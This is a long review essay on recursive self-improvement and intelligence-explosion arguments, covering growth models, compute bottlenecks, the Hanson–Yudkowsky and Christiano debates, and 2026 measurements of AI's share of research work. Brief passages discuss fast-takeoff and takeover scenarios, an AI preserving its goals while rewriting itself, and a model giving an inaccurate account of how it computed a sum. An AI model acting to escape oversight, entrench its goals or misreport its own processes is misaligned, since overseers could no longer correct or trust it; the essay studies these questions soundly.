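Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central values were between 1.2 and 1.9. They measured effort by counting research papers in each field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers and owe a lot to research on vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so counting more academic research might raise the estimate of *r*. To measure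 results, they had only an average rate of progress, and had to assume that it was constant.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated that if *r* stayed at those central values after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Both conditions would be hard to meet. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* (2026) raises the possibility that *r* starts above 1 and then falls, for instance because research comes to depend more on computing.

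### More copies or better minds

Another weakness of the model is that it treats every gain as more workers. This implies that enough copies of a weak AI would equal a strong one, which is like saying that enough first-year students would equal the best researcher in the field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

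Research needs many kinds of task, and plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Tadepalli assumes, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour gives at most about six times the research that people would produce alone. If it can do 90 per cent, the limit rises to about 370 times. But an AI that learns new tasks without becoming more efficient has to spread the same computing over more of them. Learning new tasks and becoming more efficient therefore have separate returns, and growth keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

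Tadepalli's estimates are 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that varied each input within its uncertainty, an explosion occurred 49 per cent of the time. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. Existing measurements of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49 per cent mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate.

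In 1998, Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would be good at making its existing abilities more efficient but would get stuck on creating new ones. In Tadepalli's simulations, however, efficiency had the lower return 80 per cent of the time. The comparison is imperfect because most of the research behind the historical data was done by people, who could already invent new architectures. A program working alone might still get stuck where Yudkowsky predicted.

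### When thinking has to wait for experiments

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and thinking are *complements*, each is of limited use without the other, and a vast AI workforce with a fixed number of computers would soon have to wait to run its experiments. If they are *substitutes*, researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by thinking more, for example by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones.

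Davidson illustrated the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* with a standard formula for combining two inputs. If the inputs are moderately complementary, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. (The exact ceiling is 2^5, or 32, if the inputs have equal weight.) Growth under this formula cannot run away, but at thirty times today's pace, a year's progress would take about 12 days. A bottleneck strong enough to rule out an explosion could therefore still allow an enormous acceleration.

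In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought from 2014 to 2024. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, which is how far a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative prices change. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

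The first estimate was 2.58. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, which is what happens when one input can replace another.

For their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at the scale of the largest current models instead of raw computing. The result was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that cannot replace each other at all. Leading models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as buyers do when they have no alternative.

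The same purchasing data therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether useful experiments must grow along with the leading models. The data are also not good enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true share changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

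In their model, an explosion is impossible when inputs are complements, unless proportional improvements get *easier* to find as software gets better. They consider that implausible, because human researchers working at a steady rate would then be enough to cause an explosion. Better algorithms do not relieve the shortage either, because although they make every experiment more productive, they also improve the leading models that the experiments have to match.

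By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, its staff 2.3-fold and the efficiency of training language models threefold. If computing counts for two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third, *r* is about 0.96. That assumes both inputs keep growing together. If computing is fixed, a tenfold increase in AI labour raises total input only 2.15-fold, because the cube root of 10 is about 2.15. Fixing computing therefore divides every estimate of *r* by three, so 0.96 becomes 0.32 and even the highest of their central estimates, 1.9, falls to about 0.6.

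Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. A fixed advantage of this kind would not be enough in Whitfill and Wu's model. If a thousandth-scale experiment were as informative as a full-scale one, companies could run a thousand times as many, but the number would still be limited. The AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as it improved.

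If Yudkowsky was right that understanding reduces the number of trials needed, a program that knows why a training method works should need fewer runs to improve it. If this reduction grows with the program's ability, thought can substitute for computing. If it soon levels off, the speed of progress will depend on the companies' computers. To test this, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. A convincing test at the largest scale would need a leading lab's computers, which few people have.

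### Can a system design its better?

All these models assume that a system can design something more capable than itself, at least at first. Yampolskiy collected arguments against this assumption, including an attempted proof. It starts with a program that, by definition, cannot solve some hard problem. If the program rewrites itself and the new version solves the problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy concludes that no program can deliberately give itself an ability it lacks.

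The argument works only if "able" covers everything the program might do after any amount of rewriting. That definition is too broad, since it would also mean that a newborn baby can do calculus. Ability ordinarily means what a system can do now, in a reasonable time, and this can change. A slow search routine may need a week to go through a database. If it spends an hour writing a faster version of itself that finishes in a minute, it has gained a useful ability, even though the slow version could eventually have produced the same answer.

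Another argument uses *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Without outside input, a program cannot write another whose complexity is much greater than its own. Yampolskiy cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that after *n* rounds of self-improvement, a program's complexity can have grown only in proportion to log(*n*), roughly the number of digits in *n*. This limits a program's information but not its skill, since Google DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go programs began with little more than the rules. The proof also doesn't cover the information a seed AI could take in from experiments and books.

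Physics limits how many operations a computer of a given size and energy supply can perform, and some problems have no general solution at any level of intelligence. Other tasks leave no room for improvement. Researchers have solved checkers, for example, so no future program can improve on the perfect play already known. Yampolskiy accepts that current systems are probably very far below the physical limits, and that a program that reached them would still look superintelligent to us. These limits would end the growth, but they do not make *r* less than 1 today.

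A more practical obstacle on his list is telling whether a change is an improvement, since proofs and tests can only partly establish this. Small bugs that are harmless at first can also pile up over many versions until the program misjudges its successors. Either problem would reduce the gain from each round of self-improvement, because some work would go into changes that do not help.

The obstacle closest to Yudkowsky's theory is self-understanding. A squirrel cannot work out how its own brain operates, and Yampolskiy suggests that a seed AI might lose the ability to understand itself as it became more complex. He adds that a program simulating all of itself would need all its memory for the simulation, leaving none to record the result. But a program can improve one part of itself without simulating the whole. Programmers regularly improve systems that none of them understands as a whole,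 by dividing them into parts with simple connections. A seed AI could do the same as long as it kept its own design divided in this way.

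## One self-improving program or many toolmakers

When a seed AI improves its own parts one at a time, the whole cycle of improvement happens within one program. Most technology has instead developed through many toolmakers, who buy other people's tools, copy their ideas and sell the results, so each improvement spreads through many firms. Robin Hanson expected AI to develop this way too, and first argued the point with Yudkowsky in 1998. If he is right, a single program is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world, however well it understands itself.

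### Large insights and small ones

Hanson proposed a test on the mailing list where Yudkowsky had announced his web document. If half a dozen big insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. This was very far from true, and Hanson took this as a sign that the field depends on many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to collect.

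Yudkowsky replied that a short statement can still take years to understand. He summarized general relativity in two sentences, saying that gravity is a curvature of space-time and that a freely falling object follows a straight line through it. He then summarized five landmarks of AI research in about a line each. His summary of neural networks was that many small trainable elements can capture a pattern nobody has explicitly programmed.

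His reply shows that the one-page test fails but leaves much of Hanson's conclusion intact, because a student of relativity spends those years learning what many other people worked out. A seed AI could read all that too, but it is unclear how much it would still need from other people afterwards.

They also disagreed about whether anything had improved itself before. Hanson said cultures had, because they choose what to teach their young. Yet he argued that only growth rates had ever changed suddenly, not levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, for instance, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky counted only changes to intelligence itself. He applied the same standard later when he classed culture as weak self-improvement.

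### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the argument again in late 2008, in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.

In "Fund UberTool?", Hanson says that one type of tool *aids* another if people use the first when they improve the second. These relations can form a cycle, as when a text editor helps programmers write a better compiler, which then makes the editor faster. When the cycles are short and the aid is strong, a set of tools can improve very quickly for a while. These bursts usually end, and by Hanson's count no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

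Hanson then asks the reader to imagine an investor reading the business plan of a firm called UberTool. The firm has found a set of tools that aid one another, and it plans to spend millions on improving them. It will keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. Once its costs are low enough, it will suddenly expand and dominate most industries. The payoff is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment, so Hanson asks what would convince anyone that the chance is even that high.

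His next post, "Engelbart as UberTool?", gives a real example. Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. He then led a skilled team that built such tools for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Few people have had such a head start in such an important technology.

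Engelbart never claimed that his team might take over the world, and it never came close. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that it had merely missed a few key ideas, and thought that even traveling forward in time to see modern software would not have helped it much. Useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single one, to succeed where UberTool would fail.

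The loss of funding makes the case weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, since nobody knows what the team would have produced with another twenty years of funding. But the team had already used its own tools for several years when the money ran out. If those tools had made it dramatically better at building tools, some sign of this should have appeared by then.

### Why the mouse was not enough

Yudkowsky's answer was that a mouse "isn't recursive enough". He arranged the causes of human achievement as a tree, in which a change near the root affects everything above it. Evolution, which shaped the brain, is at the root. The levels above it are, in order, the brain's own machinery, which its owner cannot inspect; methods such as science; particular knowledge, such as how gravity works; and tasks such as building a bridge. Engelbart could change only the upper levels, whereas an AI that rewrote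 its own thinking would change the machinery itself.

In a comment, Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10 per cent more productive. He also pointed out that many innovations bring something new under deliberate control, and asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive.

"Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" replied that the gain in office work matters less than how much of that gain goes into making still better tools. Suppose Engelbart expects word processing to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimates tenfold how much of their effort goes into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain is then 2 per cent, because most of the work of finding a good argument happens in parts of the brain that a word processor can't improve.

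If UberTool produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making its staff 50 per cent more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 per cent, because the other 99 per cent comes from outside the firm, where its secret tools have no effect. Its staff would have to become 99 times as productive for their own work to equal what the firm gets from everyone else.

No human team has managed that, because a firm cannot copy its best engineers. A program that did the engineering could run as many copies of itself as it had computers for. This is the best part of Yudkowsky's reply. It requires only that the program can do the work that firms now buy or borrow from outsiders, not that it has any special insight into its own mind.

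Even then, the program would need time. If its output doubles every six months, it takes more than three years to become 99 times as productive, which is long enough for rivals to copy its methods or hire its makers. If its output doubles every week, it takes less than seven weeks. According to Hanson, whether one competitor can pull ahead depends partly on how easily information leaks, whether firms need one another's products, and whether quality comes from a few crucial choices or many small ones. He thought farming and industry had produced less one-sided victories than early life did, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

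Yudkowsky himself made part of the case for a gradual spread. In "Total Nano Domination", he points out that machines' ability to build copies of themselves comes in degrees. A factory might make 25 per cent of its own parts, then 90, then 99, and still have to buy one expensive chip. By the time one country can make the last part, its rivals may be at 95 per cent, so no single country would suddenly win.

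The same post describes a race that ends differently. Several countries are trying to run detailed simulations of human brains on very fast computers, and one succeeds a day before the others. If its simulated researchers think ten thousand times faster than people, they do about a year's work in the first hour. If they use that year to become ten times faster, they do more than a decade's work in the second hour. Yudkowsky told this story, whose details he did not believe, to show that a race becomes less stable as the competitors contain more of what they need to improve. By contrast, a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let its owner take over the world, because the chip factories would not come with it.

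### What happened to the 2008 positions

Hanson expected simulated brains to come before AI written from scratch. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain simulation, which makes Hanson's position less relevant, and that Paul Christiano has taken over the case for gradual change.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the question in writing. Hanson had expected AI to need separate knowledge for each field, collected slowly by many groups, but Yudkowsky said that events from 2015 to 2020 had gone even further against Hanson than Yudkowsky himself had expected. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had suddenly overtaken the best human Go players, its AlphaFold 2 had astonished researchers who predict protein shapes, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned to write about almost anything from a single training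 method.

GPT-3 is the best of the three examples because it showed how much one general method could learn. The Go result is weaker evidence. Christiano pointed out that individual programmers had written the leading Go programs before DeepMind assigned a large team to the problem, so a jump was likely whatever the nature of intelligence. He expected much smaller jumps where many companies were already spending heavily.

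None of the three systems rewrote itself, so they are also imperfect evidence for seed AI. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in an exchange with the AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* Nineteen years after coining "seed AI", he preferred to ask about "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further improvement. He now treated recursive self-improvement as only one part of that question.

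### The mediocre self-improver

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the essay Yudkowsky was answering in 2021, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. People will use the mediocre one because it is still valuable. AI research will therefore speed up, and the world will already have changed by the time the great one arrives. This is Christiano's main argument, and it does not depend on many firms trading small insights.

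He called this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. He defined it as world output doubling over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the fastest rate the world economy has ever sustained.

Suppose that AI's contribution to AI research doubles every year, while people's stays the same. Three years before AI matches the human researchers, it adds an eighth to their output. One year before, it adds half. One year after, the total is three times what people would achieve alone. Progress accelerates throughout, with no sudden jump when AI matches the human researchers.

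Christiano therefore expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. He asked why this should happen only once AI could double its ability in ten seconds. If one system could go through runaway self-improvement in a day, then years earlier another system could have done so in a month, and it would have done so first.

Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops do not behave like this, and returned to the example of the nuclear pile. Two piles can be almost identical in design, but after 10,000 generations, one with a multiplication factor of 0.999 has about one neutron left for every 22,000 it started with, while one with a factor of 1.001 has about 22,000 times as many as it started with. He accepted that a mediocre self-improver might come first, but said it might come only a month or an hour before the great one.

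As with Fermi's pile, the speed also depends on how long a generation lasts. With a multiplier of 1.001, a quantity takes 693 generations to double, which is 58 years if each generation of AI takes a month to design, train and test. Crossing the threshold leads to sudden growth only if the generations are very short or the multiplier soon rises far above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly finds that, for growth in general, ability cannot become infinite by a finite date, however fast the gains, unless the time for one trip round the loop shrinks towards zero.

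Christiano has also denied that AI needs to cross such a threshold by itself, because people are already making progress in AI research. An AI that joins in adds to that progress, whereas Fermi's pile had to sustain its own reaction.

### When one missing ability holds back the rest

Christiano's argument depends on a slightly worse AI being only slightly less useful. Yudkowsky's comparison of a mind's parts to organs implies the opposite. If invention depends on noticing and understanding, a program could have excellent memory, speed and knowledge of programming and still be nearly useless at redesigning itself. These would all become valuable at once when the program gained the missing ability.

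*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* contrasts guns, which improved gradually, with nuclear weapons, which arrived suddenly. Early guns were worse than crossbows and got better through a long series of separate inventions, whereas a nuclear chain reaction does not occur at all until several breakthroughs are combined. Aircraft also appeared suddenly, but partly because few people were working on them. That explanation is unlikely to apply to AI, which attracts enormous investment. The essay concludes that recursive self-improvement is not by itself an argument for a sudden change. Someone who expects one must also show why systems just below some level of ability cannot improve themselves while those just above it can.

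The proposed order of abilities could be that reason. Suppose research has one stage that only people can do, such as recognising why a design works, and that this stage takes half their time. An AI that does everything else instantly can only double the pace. If a new version then does the missing stage 50 times faster than people, the pace jumps from 2 times the original to 100 times. But if one version halves the time for that stage and the next halves it again, the pace goes from 2 to 4 to 8. The size of the jump therefore depends on whether the missing ability comes all at once or gradually.

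Christiano expects self-improving AI to come by degrees, because it would be so valuable that companies would give up speed or money to get a crude version early and improve it from there. Yudkowsky's best counterexample is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, yet they do not get 10 per cent of the way to building a spaceship. A fairly small change to the brain made people good at thousands of things that natural selection had never tested. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make every version of an AI useful.

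That reply explains why the human case might be a poor guide, but it does not show that a crude version of every ability exists for engineers to find. The evidence from actual systems is mixed. STOP's improver got worse with GPT-3.5 and better with GPT-4, which looks like a threshold, but crossing it brought no runaway growth. The Karel model's abilities to track and write programs improved gradually and together, which looks more like Christiano's picture.

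Current methods of building AI also support his view. Yudkowsky imagined people assembling a mind from separate parts, one of which could be missing. A language model acquires all its abilities in the same training, and a smaller version tends to be worse at nearly everything rather than missing a single ability. This makes a hidden bottleneck less likely but does not rule one out, because an ability that the training does not reward may stay weak in every version.

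Christiano does accept that a sudden takeoff is very likely in one case. People might refuse, or be unable, to use AI for AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then start using it later. By then the AI would be far better than the mediocre self-improver they had not used, so the effect would be the same as if the ability itself had arrived late.

### Research without a self-modifying agent

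K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, accepts that AI may improve very quickly but sees no need for a self-improving program. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he starts by observing that AI research consists of tasks, which AI can come to do like any others. One system might write training code, another might choose data, and a third might test the results. He calls each a *service*, and services can include developing new services. Together, these services could eventually do everything people expect from a superintelligent mind.

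Drexler's account differs from Hanson's because the services Drexler describes could all belong to one company, and from Christiano's because it concerns how the work is organised more than how fast it goes. Drexler calls research automation the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He argues that a self-transforming agent has no natural role on that path, since anything able to improve such an agent could speed up ordinary research first. By the time a strongly self-modifying agent was easy to build, the world would already have superhuman services and less use for the agent.

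AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini's training fits the description, since AI helped to make better AI without any program rewriting itself.

Drexler thinks this arrangement has safety advantages because people can guide and check the services from outside the central research loop, without slowing every step, and each service can have a limited task. He presents the model partly as a description of how AI is developing and partly as advice. The advice is needed because, as he acknowledges, nothing in the model stops people from using the services to build a dangerous agent.

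Drexler's picture, which splits the work among services, makes the order of abilities harder to apply. One service could notice a fault, another could propose a repair and a third could test it, so no single system would have to pass through all four stages. But somebody must still know how the services affect one another, and Drexler's picture removes this need less convincingly than it removes the need for a single self-improving program. A service that makes training data easier to process may remove the rare examples that another service relies on. If no service represents the whole design, people must supply that understanding, or the system must find such conflicts by testing.

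### Whether the argument needs a seed AI

In 2022, Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came close to dropping the idea of seed AI. He wrote that the important conclusion from recursive self-improvement had always been that a sufficiently intelligent AI would soon improve far beyond people, by whatever route, not that people should expect a seed AI. In his view, the main surprise of the previous decade was that developers might stumble into a very powerful AI before it had done much to improve itself. He also thought that a cleanly designed mind would be easier for a program to start rewriting than a huge, opaque neural network, so self-modification might begin only after the most dangerous period was over.

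Christiano replied that this did not address the real disagreement. He considered improving AI an ordinary skilled job, and saw no reason to expect AI to master it suddenly while still being poor at everything else. He expected AI to become superhuman at it at around the same time as at other work, and guessed that AI would surpass people on between 15 and 60 per cent of other tasks first. By the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, he thought, similar systems should be earning at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year elsewhere.

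He also challenged Yudkowsky's old reason for expecting AI to be exceptionally good at programming, which was the codic cortex, a new sense designed for code. The systems that had learned to write code by 2022 used much the same styles and tools as human programmers and showed no sign of such a sense. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, though the Karel model suggests that training can produce something similar without anyone designing it.

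In reply, Soares said that he and Yudkowsky had probably failed to separate two thresholds. One is the point where a mind can usefully rewrite itself. The other is whatever threshold humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, which let one kind of brain learn every science. He now thought the second might come first. That is a substantial retreat from the 1998 theory, in which self-redesign was the route to high intelligence. It also means that the argument for a sudden change rests mostly on human evolution, a single case produced by a process very unlike AI development.

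### One phrase for two processes

When AI systems began to do real research work, many people called the resulting feedback "recursive self-improvement". In 2025 some writers on AI safety complained that the phrase now covered any use of AI to speed up AI research. Yudkowsky had meant a program that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. Current systems have no special insight into their own workings. They help with research much as human researchers do, by choosing data, adjusting settings and running tests, and the result is usually a different model.

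Others have adopted the wide meaning on purpose. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term "very inclusively", from cases where people still do almost all the work to those where AI does all of it. This usage covers AIs that build entirely new systems as well as those that edit their own files, and even improvement that soon fizzles out. It is close to what Hanson wanted in 2008, when he asked why only changes to a mind's own architecture should count.

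The wide meaning fits the growth models, which depend on whether better AI improves AI research and by how much, regardless of whether the improved system is the old one or its replacement. It also includes programs that write training code for their successors but never change their own weights. Such programs could affect the future of AI as much as programs that change their own.

Reasoning that depended on the AI understanding itself does not carry over to the wide meaning of self-improvement. Suppose an AI finds that its working memory is too small for research. In the narrow sense, it knows which part of itself to enlarge, makes the change and carries on within minutes. In the wide sense, it may know that its memory is poor without knowing why, so it designs new training exercises, waits weeks or months for the training to finish, and tests whether the new model remembers more. Yudkowsky's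 expectation of an extremely fast takeoff came largely from the first process, so evidence of the second supports it much less.

The difference also matters for safety. An AI that understood how its own goals were stored could try to preserve them when it rewrote itself. An AI that trains a successor through examples and rewards cannot be sure what goals the successor has learned, and its human makers face the same difficulty. But people have more chances to inspect a research process that leaves behind code, data and test results than one that happens inside a single running program.

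Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, could bring the two meanings back together. AIs are good at long, repetitive tasks, and one with the right tools could examine and adjust millions of small circuits in its own network. This is roughly what Yudkowsky described in 1999, except that people would have built the AI's sense for its own design after its intelligence instead of before.

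## How the predicted stages compare with AI in 2026

An AI can be well advanced in one respect and hardly started in another. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky therefore described the growth of a seed AI with several sequences of stages, which he called epochs. Three of the sequences are about self-improvement, and they cover how well the AI understands its own code, what kind of improvements it makes to itself, and how much of the work it does compared with its programmers.

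| Stage | Understanding of its own code | Kind of self-improvement | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes code without changing the algorithm, as an optimising compiler does | Applies a few rigid routines until they have nothing left to change | Adds nothing noticeable to what a programmer can do with an ordinary compiler |
| 2 | Changes algorithms to fit simple beliefs about what the code is for | Finds improvements by search, and needs exponentially more computing for steady gains | Improves a handful of components, too few to speed up the project much |
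| 3 | Connects simple measures of useful thinking to particular algorithms, so it can invent and test new ones | Always has many improvements in view, perhaps all minor, but only the programmers open up new kinds | Makes a significant contribution, but progress depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity |
| 4 | Connects an idea of intelligence, through knowledge of its own thinking, to its code and stored data, and can add a new process that contributes to intelligence | Sometimes makes itself intelligent enough to see new kinds of improvement | Makes roughly the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time |

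Yudkowsky's example of fitting algorithms to purposes was an AI that recognizes what two versions of a *stack* have in common. A stack is a store from which a program always takes the most recently added item. One version keeps the items side by side in memory, while the other scatters them and links each to the next. No AI in 2002 could work out for itself what they had in common. He also warned that an AI able to invent algorithms might invent only bad ones, so even an AI at the highest level of understanding in the table might not improve on its programmers' work.

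### How long AI can work alone

The share of the work is the easiest of the three to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks. It then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's *time horizon*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, these models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

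Expert opinion in 2025 was very different. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes models that outperformed people on METR's AI research problems for the first two hours but then fell behind. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that makes training data for AI programmers, said in the same article that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software tasks by itself.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. The November figure is close to her original forecast, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks by then.

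The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the human times for the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). When ErnestScribbler recalculated the results to include the uncertainty about human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). But if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon given as 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

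The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the growth rate. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth look more impressive than it was, but all the growth since March 2025 has been in the harder range.

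### Work on real projects

Real work often lacks the clear instructions and scoring method that come with a benchmark task, but one large project did have a clear standard. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude converted Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Nobody could carefully read nearly 49,000 lines a day, but the supervision could work because the old program already defined what the new one should do.

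AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In 2024, it wrote just over a quarter of the code at Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company has built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

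OpenAI also released figures on how much its researchers use AI. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August for every day a human researcher worked. That is about one agent running day and night for each researcher. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time. The median researcher used about $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

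Running time is a poor measure of results, because an agent can spend all night on a failed attempt. OpenAI's November success rates are more informative. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for *inference* (running a model after its training).

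These results are much weaker than a 27-hour horizon suggests. By METR's definition, a system that completes about half of its two-to-four-hour tasks has a horizon of roughly three hours. Naam (2026) makes the comparison at a stricter standard of 80 per cent success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and finds that METR-style estimates are 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times Google's. He attributes the gap to real work being far messier than a benchmark. Part of the gap may come from his method, since he inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on other tests, but the OpenAI figures also show a gap and don't depend on that inference.

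Another approach is to estimate how much AI speeds up research, as METR did at Anthropic in October. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. If the pace doubled, the increase makes up half of the present pace, and Anthropic would probably lose more than a quarter of that pace without the additional help from AI.

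METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. This finding is relevant to the disputed estimates of returns to software research, but outsiders cannot check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

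On this evidence, AI does a significant share of the work and has begun to make the same kinds of improvement as its developers, which puts it between Yudkowsky's last two stages. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The agents now put in more hours than the researchers, who keep their lead through better judgement. Yudkowsky had suggested that programmers might keep their lead at this point because there would be many of them or because the AI would be slow.

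### Reading code and reading weights

Understanding is harder to place on the scale because Yudkowsky assumed an AI's abilities would mostly be in code that someone had designed. A simple program for running a language model can be less than a thousand lines long, but almost everything the model can do depends on its weights. GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights in 2020.

Models have reached the third stage with ordinary code, which they read and rewrite well. When Claude converted Bun from Zig to Rust, it often had to work out which part of the program was responsible for a piece of memory and for how long. Zig leaves much of this to the programmer, but Rust's compiler normally rejects a program unless it can confirm that the program uses memory safely. This work is much harder than recognising two versions of a stack. Models can also invent and test new algorithms, as AlphaEvolve did when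 it sped up Gemini's training.

Weights differ from source code because nobody wrote them. They have no names, comments or separate files to show which numbers belong together or what they do. Neither a model nor the people who trained it can read its weights as a design.

A model might still be able to notice something about its own activity as it runs. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added this pattern to the model's activity in another conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without one, so its detections were probably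 genuine.

Detecting a strange thought is also much easier than knowing how one thinks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer. Another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, and the two parts together produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school. That explanation came from what people had written about addition, but the model had learned a different way to add during training.

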